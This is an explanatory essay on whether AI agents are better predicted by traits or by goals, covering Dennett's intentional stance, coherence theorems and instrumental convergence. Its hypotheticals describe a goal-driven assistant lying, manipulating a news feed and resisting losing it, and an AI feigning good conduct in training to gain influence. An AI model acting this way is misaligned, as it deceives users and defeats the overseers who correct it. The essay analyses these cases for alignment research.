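# Traits or Goals: Using Prediction to Decide Which Description of an Agent Is Correct

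## What are the two descriptions, and where do their predictions differ?

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. People who want to predict what an agent will do usually describe either its traits, such as honesty or caution, or its goals, such as making money or curing a disease. The choice between these descriptions now matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because an AI system that is simply honest and one that pursues some outcome by honest means can behave identically for a long time and then begin to behave differently. One proposal is that the correct description is the one that better predicts what the agent does, especially in unfamiliar situations and after the agent has become more capable.

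A dispositional description states what an agent tends to do in given kinds of situation, such as "does not lie when asked a question". "Character" usually means a bundle of these dispositions. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* defines it as "a set of stable behavioural dispositions" that shapes how an agent acts. Under an outcome-maximizing description, the agent chooses whatever it expects to bring about the states of the world it ranks highest. A utility function expresses this ranking by giving each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent supposedly prefers. If P(s | a) is the probability of state s after action a, and U(s) is the utility of that state, the agent takes the available action with the largest sum, over all states, of P(s | a) × U(s).

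Both descriptions are attempts to summarize a policy, which is the full mapping from what an agent observes to what it does, or to the probabilities of what it does. An observer sees only a small part of the policy and uses a description to predict the rest. A utility function, together with the agent's beliefs, determines nearly everything the agent will do. A disposition such as "does not lie" determines much less, because it rules out some actions but leaves open which of the others the agent will take. A fair comparison therefore usually tests a utility function against several dispositions at once.

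The filling-in is hardest in out-of-distribution situations and after capability gains. A situation is out of distribution when it differs in kind from those in which the agent learned its behavior or observers watched it. A capability gain is an increase in what the agent can do, through better planning, more knowledge or a wider set of available actions.

An agent with a character can still plan. *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that tries to be a good friend. Being a good friend sometimes requires organizing a birthday party, so the AI works out which steps will lead to a party and takes them. This planning is an inner loop that serves an outer loop of embodying a trait. Seeing an agent pursue an outcome for an afternoon is therefore little evidence for the outcome-maximizing description, under which one ranking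 of outcomes governs all of the agent's choices.

### The honest assistant

Suppose an AI assistant has answered questions for a year and nobody has caught it lying. One observer concludes that it does not assert falsehoods, while another concludes that it minimizes the number of false beliefs in the world.

"Does not assert falsehoods" rules out only sincere assertions of things that the assistant believes to be false. An honest assistant can still be mistaken, and it can write a villain's speech on request. Developers aim for something close to this. Anthropic describes the behavior it wants from its AI model, Claude, in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It wants Claude to avoid even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwelcome gift, but it does not count a persuasive essay or a role-play as lying when the user has asked for it. These norms cover only Claude's own assertions and leave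 open how Claude values honesty in general. A trained model may not live up to such a document, so the assistant in the example remains imaginary.

The two descriptions predict the same behavior in ordinary conversation but differ in less ordinary cases. In ordinary conversation, a true answer is an honest act, and it also tends to leave the listener with fewer false beliefs. A lie would add a false belief and, if discovered, would make the listener doubt later true answers.

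| Situation | "It does not assert falsehoods" | "It minimizes the number of false beliefs in the world" |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks an ordinary factual question | True answer | True answer |
| One lie would prevent five lies | No lie | A lie, if the assistant expects it to work |
| The assistant could stop other people's lies | No lie in the process; no prediction about whether it steps in | It steps in wherever it expects the count to fall, by whatever means lower it most |
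| The assistant gains new means of influence | The same refusal to lie, with more options open | It uses the new means to lower the count |

Whether to tell one lie to prevent five is a standard case in moral philosophy. The philosopher Douglas Portmore says that a moral view contains an "agent-centered restriction" if it forbids an agent to perform an act of some type even to prevent two or more others from each performing a comparable act. The same conflict can arise between one agent's own acts at different times. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025), an essay on whether AIs with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely, gives the example of an agent that asks of each action whether it involves lying, and refrains if it does. This agent may refuse to lie now even when refusing will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. Carlsmith writes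 that anyone who reinterprets the agent as trying to minimize lies, or even just its own lies, will "make bad predictions".

To predict whether a minimizing assistant will lie here, the observer has to know, or guess, how likely the assistant thinks its lie is to work. Suppose each lie produces one false belief, and let p be the assistant's own estimate of the probability that its lie would prevent the other five. Honesty leaves five false beliefs, and lying leaves 1 + 5(1 − p) on average, so a minimizer lies whenever p is above 0.2. A refusal to lie at p = 0.9 therefore contradicts the minimizing description, while a refusal at p = 0.1 fits both descriptions.

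The third row is less clean than it looks. Suppose the assistant notices that a salesman is about to mislead a customer, and it warns the customer truthfully. A minimizer would do that. So would an honest agent that also happens to be considerate. And there is a type of agent in between, which The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, an essay on virtue ethics and AI, sums up in the formula "promote x x-ingly": an agent devoted to honesty tries to spread honesty, but by honest means. The Gradient sketches how such an agent would score an action a:

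V(a) = f(honesty of a) + g(expected honesty of the agent's future actions, given a)

Both f and g have upper and lower bounds, and the bounds on g are tighter. Suppose, for illustration, that f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 3. A flagrant lie now lowers f by ten points, and future honesty can raise g by at most three, so the agent refuses to tell the lie however many later lies it would prevent. It would accept giving a slightly evasive answer that lowers f by one point and raises g by two. This agent cares about an outcome but still won't tell a flagrant lie to prevent more lies, which is the trade that defines the minimizer. Openly campaigning against other people's lies is therefore weak evidence for the minimizing description, and lying to stop them would be much stronger evidence.

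The last row involves a capability gain, such as the operator putting the assistant in charge of a news feed with millions of readers. An agent with a disposition against lying would still reject any new action that involves lying. An agent that minimizes false beliefs would choose the best of all the actions now available, which may be very different from what it did before. It might bury true stories that readers tend to misunderstand, or plant a useful fiction. It would also have a reason to resist losing the feed, since it would then correct fewer people. The number of false beliefs, taken literally, also falls when there are fewer people to hold them.

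None of this shows up in the year of truthful answers. If both descriptions gave the same probability to every answer in the record, the record does not change the odds between them, however long it is.

The minimizing description in the table deliberately counts false beliefs wherever they occur and whoever caused them, so it has predictions of its own that can fail. A defender of maximizing might object that this utility function is a convenient choice, and propose one that scores only whether the assistant itself lies. Philosophers do build theories this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a theory on which people must keep the Ten Commandments and builds a counterpart that ranks outcomes by whether the agent has kept them. Both theories give the same verdicts about lying and murder.

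### The argument from human character

The choice between descriptions would matter less if every capable agent ended up as a maximizer. According to the influential "instrumental convergence" argument in AI safety, agents with many different goals will tend to pursue the same few subgoals, including power, because power helps with almost any goal. *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs?* asks whether this argument also applies to agents built around traits. If developers aim for an AI that maximizes human flourishing and get one that maximizes something subtly different, the result could be disastrous, because the best way to maximize the wrong thing may be to take over the world first. If they aim for a loyal friend and get something subtly different, it is much less obvious that the AI would take over the world.

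Human behavior is the first reason to take trait-driven agents seriously. Some people stay honest or loyal for decades. They make long plans and carry them out, and their choices are consistent from year to year, yet it is hard to name an outcome they are maximizing. If some people are coherent without maximizing an outcome, then a coherent AI need not be a maximizer either.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) surveys the limits of rational choice theory as a description of people, noting that preferences fail to capture the content of human values and that utility functions leave no room for values a person cannot measure against one another. It also draws on arguments that a rational agent need not follow expected utility theory, the probability-weighted sum described above. The Gradient goes further, claiming that rational people do not have final goals at all. Its main example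 is a mathematician who does excellent mathematics partly because excellent work tends to lead to more of it, and whose work has no natural division into means and end. The claim seems too strong as a description of everyone, since some people plainly organize their lives around one result, but the argument needs only some people to be like the mathematician.

Carlsmith argues that an agent that refuses to lie need not be incoherent. At any one moment, its preferences can be consistent, with no circles in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But it doesn't have a single utility function that stays fixed over time. On Monday it cares about not lying on Monday, and on Tuesday it cares about not lying on Tuesday. Carlsmith sees nothing in the usual theorems about coherent choice that forbids this.

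Even if all of that is right, the argument shows only that an agent can be coherent without maximizing an outcome. It doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such an agent. It also depends on people having stable characters, an empirical claim that psychologists have disputed.

A serious objection is that a trait may be the visible result of a goal. A shopkeeper who has given correct change for thirty years may be honest, or he may have worked out that a reputation for honesty is profitable, in which case he will stay honest only while that remains true. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that a virtue looks less like a source of motivation than like the policy that some motivation generates. He compares this to a chess program, whose table of piece values does not clearly determine any one move but affects almost all of them. Someone who catalogued the program's habits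 would therefore describe its play accurately but miss what produces it. The commenter had also looked for a general way to turn intelligence into action without predicting consequences, and had found nothing convincing. Another reply disputes this view on the grounds that practical wisdom in Aristotle's ethics already includes foresight about consequences, which the virtuous person uses to act in keeping with the virtues rather than to optimize an outcome.

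An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, illustrates the opposing view with an AI in training that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. If it is competent, it will act in ways that gain it influence once its developers deploy it, because influence means more paperclips later. Training then selects for the paperclip goal through whatever conduct serves it, and honest conduct may serve it very well. The honest assistant's record is therefore compatible with either description, and informed people still disagree widely about which is right. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *Contra strong coherence*, one side sees learned behavior as heuristics that particular contexts activate, rather than as a simple unified utility function. A reply expects the AI systems that decide humanity's fate, for good or ill, to be coherent maximizers of expected utility.

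### Desirability, prediction and mechanism

Disputes about traits and goals often conflate three questions: which behavior people should want from an agent, which description better predicts its behavior, and which description matches its internal workings.

Much of the writing on AI character is about what people should want. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says that fixed rules make a model's actions more predictable but can misfire in situations nobody anticipated. *Aligning to Virtues* says that rigid principles are often too restrictive or too permissive. Anthropic openly accepts this drawback for a short list of "hard constraints". Claude should not, for example, undermine appropriate human oversight even where doing so would prevent someone else's far more dangerous bioweapons attack. A reader may find that admirable or perverse, but neither judgment is evidence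 about what the model will do. Someone can believe that an honest assistant ought to tell one lie to prevent five others and still correctly predict that it will refuse.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, start from the observation that if an agent behaves as if it has a certain goal or belief, an observer can make reasonable predictions about what it will do in novel situations, including ones where thorough safety testing is out of reach. They then derive bounds on what an observer can predict from behavior alone, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent. A dispositional description also has to predict what the agent will do in these novel situations.

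Mechanism is harder to identify than policy, because different mechanisms can produce the same policy. One assistant might check each sentence against its beliefs and delete the false ones, while another might calculate each time that lying is not worth the risk. As long as that calculation always favors honesty, no one could tell the two apart by talking to them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore also probes the models' internal representations for information relevant to a goal, which makes it possible to judge an agent's choices against the agent's own beliefs.

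The proposal to let prediction decide answers the second question and bears only indirectly on the third. If the calculating assistant and the checking assistant would behave differently once lying became safe, then a description that keeps predicting correctly across such changes has ruled out some mechanisms. How much more its success establishes is contested. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, holds that the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one.

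## Can success at prediction make a description correct?

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that all there is to having beliefs and desires is being a system whose behavior people can reliably predict by treating it as having them. On this view, people can correctly say that a system has beliefs without first finding those beliefs inside its head.

Dennett distinguishes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer works out what a thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer ignores the makeup and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if the clock no longer works as designed. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as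 a rational agent. The observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation and experience, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants, given its beliefs. People who play chess against computers do this. They can't trace the circuits, but they can work out which moves would be good, and in a typical position perhaps half a dozen legal moves are any good.

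The intentional stance covers more than outcome-maximizing descriptions. An agent can want not to lie just as it can want there to be fewer lies, so Dennett's argument does not favor goals over traits. A bare trait description, such as "always arrives ten minutes late", is closer to the design stance. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) quotes an early passage in which Dennett allows that when someone is too unpredictable from the intentional stance, an observer who knows that person's patterns of response can switch to a kind of design stance.

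Dennett needs some way to keep the intentional stance from applying to everything. He notes that a lectern behaves like a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put always comes true, but observers already knew the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. A successful prediction supports a description only if the observer could not have made it as easily, or at all, without that description. By the same rule, a goal that somebody picks after seeing what an agent did is not supported by its fit with that behavior.

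### The Martian, the dots and the chess player

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that beliefs might then exist only for observers with limited minds. Suppose Martians could predict every human movement from the particles alone, and even the ink marks that will record the stock market's close several days ahead. They would not need the intentional stance. Dennett replies that they would still be missing real patterns. They could predict exactly how a broker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors, without seeing that a vast number of other motions, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

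He then imagines a contest between a Martian and a human, who both listen as Mrs. Gardner learns by telephone that her husband is bringing the boss home to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating many physical events, including how the car will slow at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. To the Martian, the human's success would look like magic. The human's prediction works because the husband would have come home with the wine through almost any sequence of physical events, and a description in terms of beliefs and desires captures what those sequences have in common. Comparing traits and goals also requires predictions that hold when the details change.

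In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses six small pictures, which he calls frames, to make the idea of a real pattern more exact. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. One program printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars, and added random noise. One frame has almost no noise, while another has so much that the bars disappear. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the frame is nearly clean, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it takes fewer bits. Dennett's criterion is that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone can think of that description.

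The saving shrinks as the noise grows. If a share q of the dots breaks the rule, an efficient code for the exceptions needs on average about 900 × H(q) bits, where

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

Listing the exceptions takes 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong, 422 bits at 10% and 730 bits at 25%, plus a little for stating the rule. At 50%, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing. Dennett's noisiest frame is like this, so the bars don't help anyone describe it, even though the same program made it.

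Dennett says the description has to belong to a general system, so naming one frame "F" and sending that single letter would be cheating. A system that can name every possible 900-dot frame needs names of up to 900 bits.

Dennett gets from dots to agents by using the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbors on will be on, and every other cell will be off. Anyone who applies this rule cell by cell can predict the grid's future perfectly. Some shapes last long enough to have names, such as the "glider", five cells that move diagonally across the grid. In principle, gliders and other shapes could make up a universal computer. One estimate for a self-reproducing version is about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three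 kilometers wide if each cell measured a millimeter.

Such a computer could play chess against itself. An observer who recognized a chess player could predict White's next move by looking for the best one, whereas an observer who saw only cells would have to calculate the states of a few trillion of them through a few hundred thousand steps. The quicker prediction could fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. Dennett holds that the chess player exists as a pattern in what the cells do. It cannot be something extra behind them, because nothing in this world is hidden and its physics is complete and known.

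### Brown and Jones

Dennett's criterion allows for several real patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones and Brown both bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated rule and allows for only 5% errors. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his rule is so easy to apply that he can place more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real and the choice between them is a trade-off between accuracy and effort.

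Brown and Jones then interpret a person, Ella. They attribute broadly similar beliefs, desires and intentions to her, but they simplify her in different ways, so they disagree on particular points and about which parts of her behavior are noise. They make a long series of bets on what she will do. Often they make the same bet and win. Sometimes they make the same bet and lose, and both attribute the loss to noise. When they bet differently, sometimes Brown wins, sometimes Jones wins, and occasionally both lose. Suppose both do well over the long run, and neither can find anything in the record that would help him improve. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact that makes one of them right about what Ella really believes and wants.

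Dennett tests this with a case in which Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Dennett argues, it does not follow that Brown understood her better. Jones can dismiss the event as noise with as much right as Brown had to dismiss his own wrong prediction about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. In the last moments the evidence would shift sharply toward Brown's prediction, but anyone who had looked closely enough to see this coming earlier would have given up the intentional stance and studied the mechanism instead.

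Many readers will resist treating those two errors as equal. Dennett says that the choice between patterns may depend on how dangerous errors are, which gives people a practical reason to prefer Brown's interpretation where lives are at stake. But that reason does not settle whether Brown's account is truer.

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones make different predictions. He also denies that every interpretation is acceptable. Someone who defends a failed prediction by saying that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates has lost the argument. People have got rich by selling astrology's patterns, but nobody has by betting on them, so astrology fails his test.

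In 1981 Dennett called the threat of radically different but equally good interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's analogy with codebreaking, in which two unrelated solutions are less likely to both make sense of a coded text the longer it is. In 1991 he granted that one interpretation may often extend better to new cases, and denied only that this must always happen.

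A trait reading and a goal reading of the honest assistant can take the place of Brown's and Jones's interpretations. Suppose two observers, one using each reading, each bet 100 times on whether the assistant will lie. They agree 90 times and are right in 84 of those cases. They disagree ten times and each is right five times, so both readings are right 89% of the time. If the disagreements show no pattern, Dennett would say that both readings describe something real and that it may be an empty question whether the assistant is "really" honest or "really" minimizing false beliefs.

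But suppose the trait reading's five winning bets all come when little is at stake, and the goal reading's five all come when a lot is. A third description, "honest unless a lot is at stake", would capture this pattern and predict better than either. A tie of Dennett's kind therefore requires that a search for such patterns finds none, including in unfamiliar situations and after the agent becomes more capable. The assistant's year of ordinary conversation is not a tie in this sense, because the two readings made the same predictions throughout.

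### Does a correct description need a matching mechanism?

According to Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor would consider this betting irrelevant, because he thinks beliefs are real only if the pattern people see in behavior also exists, more cleanly, as a pattern of structures in the brain. Behavior would then resemble the dot frames, produced by an orderly inner process with some noise added.

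Dennett replies with a second set of frames. He starts with black dots that cluster around five centers and thin out gradually, without edges. He then repeatedly places a narrow window at random on the frame, each time changing all the dots inside it to the majority color. After many rounds, fairly sharp bars appear, although no step draws a bar. A clean pattern can therefore arise without a clean original. Dennett thinks language similarly makes beliefs look more definite than they are, because people report their states of mind in sentences. Natural selection can also produce order that no inner rule spells out. For example, birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, but no bird has to represent those principles.

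Dennett admits that bars from the original program almost always end exactly at the tenth dot, the twentieth and so on, while those from the window process more often end a dot early or late. He thinks it can be rational to ignore this difference and describe both as bars. That seems right for someone who only wants to describe the frames at hand, but it is less safe for someone who wants to know what the process would do under new conditions. For example, the assistant that checks its sentences and the one that calculates the risk of lying may stop behaving alike. Fodor asks too much if he makes inner structure a condition for a description to be correct, but inner structure is still good evidence about where the description will stop working.

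The philosopher Ned Block raised a harder problem by imagining a computer that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. To reply, it finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and prints the next line. It would talk like an intelligent person, so the intentional stance would predict it very well, but Block concluded that it would have no intelligence at all.

*True Believers* comes closest to a reply when Dennett notes that adding ten percent more inputs or behaviors to a system tends to multiply its internal complexity many times over. The brain is finite and fast, so it must rely on compact principles that it can extend to new cases. If a speaker could make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, a lookup table would need about 10⁶⁰ entries, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. No actual agent works this way, but Block's argument requires only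 that such a machine be possible, so the reply does not fully answer it.

Stich makes a similar point using a concession by Dennett, who grants that people would change their minds about who has beliefs if they discovered that some "people" were puppets remotely controlled by Martians. The puppets would still be exactly as predictable as before, so if they lack beliefs, having beliefs must involve more than being predictable.

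That looks like a sound objection to Dennett's account of belief. It is weaker against the proposal about traits and goals, which concerns how to summarize a policy. If every answer in Block's table is true, "gives true answers" summarizes the table correctly and is much shorter. But the machine cannot continue past the last stored line, and its long record of true answers gives no reason to expect another one there.

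### Too many patterns

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that the criterion counts far too many patterns as real. Any data set E equals any pattern A plus a remainder, E − A, and also any other pattern B plus the remainder E − B. In measurements of sea height, for example, oceanographers find a bulge of around twenty kilometers at the equator, which they attribute to the Earth's rotation. In the same measurements, they find that the sea stands some 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, which they attribute to the uneven distribution of mass inside the Earth. The same part of the data can therefore be noise for one purpose and a pattern for another. McAllister concludes that no test separates patterns that reflect something in the world from those that do not, so if any pattern is real, all of them are.

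If he is right, the trait reading and the goal reading of an agent have the same status as any arbitrary reading. He rejects prediction as a test on the grounds that a pattern that fits old data with 10% noise is still there if it fits new data with 30%, and any limit on the permitted noise is arbitrary. He also rejects compression as a test. Suppose some cause leaves its mark on an experiment's data, and describing that mark is the best way to compress the data. An experimenter could rearrange the other causes so that an unrelated pattern compressed the new data more. The test would then pick out the unrelated pattern, even though the original cause was still leaving its mark.

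These arguments are weaker against comparing two descriptions than against dividing all patterns into real and unreal. If the trait reading errs in 5% of new cases and the goal reading in 20%, the trait reading predicts better, and we don't need to set a limit on noise to see this. More exact ways of scoring predictions also work by comparison. An arbitrary split of data into pattern and remainder need not shorten the message, because the sender has to transmit both parts. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames of 900 dots but fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ messages shorter than 890 bits, so fewer than one frame in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Most of McAllister's splits save no bits and so fail Dennett's test. Both patterns in the rearranged experiment might pass it, since Dennett never asked for the shortest description. If an experimenter has arranged for the unrelated pattern to appear,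 then something does cause it.

Others have tried to tighten or defend the criterion. James Ladyman and Don Ross, as McAllister reports them, accept a pattern as real only if it supports predictions that no other real pattern would yield with less computation. That would rule out a goal description if a simpler trait description made all the same predictions, but not if each got something right that the other missed. Suñé and Martínez derive a criterion from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces given data. Andersen (2024) argues in *Pattern Ontologies At Work* that critics who invent perverse patterns expect too much of a bare definition, which was never meant to pick out the patterns worth having. The choice between traits and goals depends instead on the purpose, which is to predict the agent in new situations.

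Tyler Millhouse objects to compression for a different reason, which is that a short description may depend on a great deal of unstated interpretation. "White takes the rook" is short, but nobody could rebuild the Game of Life grid from it. It describes the grid only when combined with a scheme for reading shapes as chess pieces and moves. With a contrived enough scheme, someone could read a chess game into almost anything. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Millhouse argues that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

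Dennett could accept this by counting the scheme toward the length of the description, much as he counts names in the case of the frames. This would lengthen descriptions of both traits and goals. "Minimizes false beliefs" is a short phrase, but it needs rules for counting false beliefs. If an observer revises those rules after every surprise, the full description grows even though the phrase stays short. The full description of "does not lie" also grows if each new lie leads to a new exception in the definition of lying.

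### Predictable mistakes

Stich objects that the intentional stance predicts what a rational agent would do, but people are often irrational in ways that others can easily predict. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. In another of his examples, Smith knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he stares at a chocolate bar for a minute, then buys it and eats it.

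Stich finds two defenses in Dennett's writings. The "hard line" is to keep the ideal of perfect rationality and hold that the concepts of belief and desire stop applying when people fall short of it. Stich points out that evolution doesn't guarantee such failures are rare, because it favors useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that avoids every food that looks like one that once made it ill will have many false beliefs about poison, and may survive because of them. The "soft line" is to start with an ideal agent, add particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning, and keep whichever imperfect agent gives the best predictions. Dennett sometimes sounds close to the soft line. In a passage that Stich quotes, he agrees that people correct their predictions with generalizations from experience, but he insists that these rest on a framework of what the agent ought to believe and want.

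Stich thinks the soft line is better but would drop the ideal altogether. He thinks people measure others against themselves, which explains why familiar errors are easy to understand and why someone who reasons very differently from us is hard to describe in terms of beliefs at all.

The soft line is enough for comparing traits with goals, because an observer can add weaknesses to either description and see whether the better predictions justify the extra length. But weaknesses such as "bad at sums" and "cannot resist chocolate" are dispositions. An observer who leaves them out and describes Smith as maximizing outcomes has to claim that Smith thinks a moment of chocolate is worth a week of hives, or that he has forgotten about the hives, and neither seems true. The best description of a person will probably include some dispositions even if they have a single overriding goal.

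### Do traits and goals have to compete?

Traits and goals may also work together in prediction, at different levels. On a hierarchical account of how people understand each other, an observer uses a person's traits, which change slowly, to infer the person's likely current goals and beliefs, and then uses those to predict actions. When a prediction fails, the observer can revise the judgment about the goal, the belief or the trait, or treat the failure as noise.

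Suppose an employer overpays a woman by mistake, and a colleague who is 80% sure she is honest wonders whether she will report it that day. The colleague thinks an honest person would want to return the money with probability 0.9, and a dishonest person with probability 0.2. Someone who wants to return it will report it that day with probability 0.7, and someone who wants to keep it with probability 0.05. With these invented figures, the probability of a report is 0.635 if she is honest (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05) and 0.18 if she is not, so the colleague expects a report with probability 0.54. If she reports the overpayment, the colleague's confidence in her honesty rises to about 93%. If she doesn't report it that day, it falls to 64%, unless the colleague decides that she has not looked at her bank account.

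The account explains how a trait can yield predictions in a new situation. An observer cannot tell from the word "honest" alone which features of the situation matter. What matters is whatever the person believes is relevant to what she wants, so the observer has to consider her beliefs and goals to apply the trait.

This is a theory about observers, and it could be true even if people had no stable traits. Trait descriptions might be only useful first guesses, which observers correct as they learn more. They might also stand in for something else that helps with prediction, such as a person's social position.

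If the hierarchical account is right, an observer needs both traits and goals to make a prediction, so the two descriptions compete much less than they appear to. Observers can still disagree about which level is fundamental. One observer of the honest assistant puts honesty at the top and expects the assistant's goals to change from one request to the next while its refusal to lie stays the same. Another puts a single ranking of outcomes at the top, treats honesty as a habit that serves that ranking, and expects the assistant to lie when lying would serve it better.

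## Can every way of acting be redescribed as maximizing something?

A comparison of trait and goal descriptions is fair only if either could turn out wrong. If any utility function is allowed, the description of an agent as maximizing outcomes can't turn out wrong, because for any policy, a simple construction gives a utility function which that policy maximizes.

Any policy can be described as maximizing expected utility. Let the utility of a complete history, meaning everything the agent observes and does, be 1 if every action in it is the one the policy gives, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, the maximum, whatever it believes about the world. If the policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, either action counts as following it. The policy is still optimal, but so is one that always takes the first action, so the utility function no longer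 determines how often the agent takes each one.

We can describe the honest assistant with a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which it tells no lies and 0 to the rest. When one lie would prevent five, the assistant refuses to tell it because a history containing its own lie scores 0. It refuses for the same reason when it is in charge of the news feed. This makes the assistant a utility maximizer, but "does not assert falsehoods" already predicted both refusals. An assistant that lied only to people called Smith would also have a utility function. To write down the function for a new situation, the observer must already know what the assistant would do there, which is what the observer wanted to find out. Dennett's description of a lectern, with beliefs and desires chosen to fit, has the same defect.

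### What coherence theorems establish

The construction matters in AI safety because of a popular argument about coherence. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives the general idea that an agent whose behavior fits no consistent ordering of preferences must be following a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. Steve Omohundro's example is a person who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so will waste a lot of money on taxis. On this argument, very capable agents will avoid such waste, so they will maximize expected utility, and so they will probably seek power and resist being shut down.

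Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the last step in 2018. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument from two premises, that any behavior maximizes some utility function and that not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function does not make an agent goal-directed. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that rewards twitching. The taxi passenger is coherent too if he values the whole history of riding in circles. Shah does think people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but he argues that the reason to expect it has to come from facts about training or about what people want, not from the mathematics.

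The twitching robot is easy to dismiss as an example because it is useless. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will*, a LessWrong post, gives a better one. One program trades only for profit, and a second program checks what the first would do. The second gets utility 1 for copying the first if the trade is legal, or for not trading if the first would break the law. The second program is useful and maximizes a utility function, yet it gives up any profit that requires breaking the law.

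The best-known theorem in this area, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences between lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. An agent's preferences fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
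- Independence: mixing X and Y with the same chance of Z does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

The theorem does not specify what counts as an outcome. Its conditions rule out many ways of acting if outcomes are states of the world at a given moment, but if they are whole histories, an observer who sees only what the agent does can always find a preference ordering that fits its behavior.

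In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, goes further than Shah and argues that none of the theorems people cite links failing to maximize expected utility to pursuing dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

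The condition Thornley doubts most is completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. This differs from indifference, because the extra dollar would make an indifferent person prefer the egg. Philosophers have tried to show that someone with such preferences can be exploited. He might turn down the egg with the dollar for the chance to choose between the album and the egg alone, then pick the egg and end up a dollar worse off. Thornley replies that he can avoid this by never choosing anything he likes less than an option he has already turned down. He would then take the album, which he doesn't like less than the egg with the dollar. Nobody could exploit him, even though no utility function represents his preferences.

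*A simple toy coherence theorem* defends coherence arguments by applying them only to the preferences that an agent's choices reveal, whatever other kinds of preference the agent has. The post grants that any policy is optimal for some utility function if rewards can be given at each step, but proves that this is no longer true when only the final state counts.

Its example, put in terms of rooms, is a robot that can move from any room to any other at each step but always stays where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it stays there when it could have gone to the hall, so its policy is optimal only if the kitchen is worth at least as much as the hall. If it starts in the hall, it stays there too, so the hall must also be worth at least as much as the kitchen. The same goes for every pair of rooms, so the policy is optimal only if all the rooms have equal value, which makes every other policy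 optimal too. A utility function over final rooms that fits the robot's behavior therefore can't be used to predict it, although the description "stays where it is" predicts it perfectly.

This answers the charge that coherence is always empty. It does not fully answer Thornley, because the proof assumes that only final states matter, and it fails when the agent is unsure what state it is in. A reader commenting under *A simple toy coherence theorem* asks why anyone should expect a superintelligent system to have a utility function of this restricted kind. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still creates some pressure toward goals, which is a claim about how agents change, not how to describe them.

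### Rewriting duties as rankings

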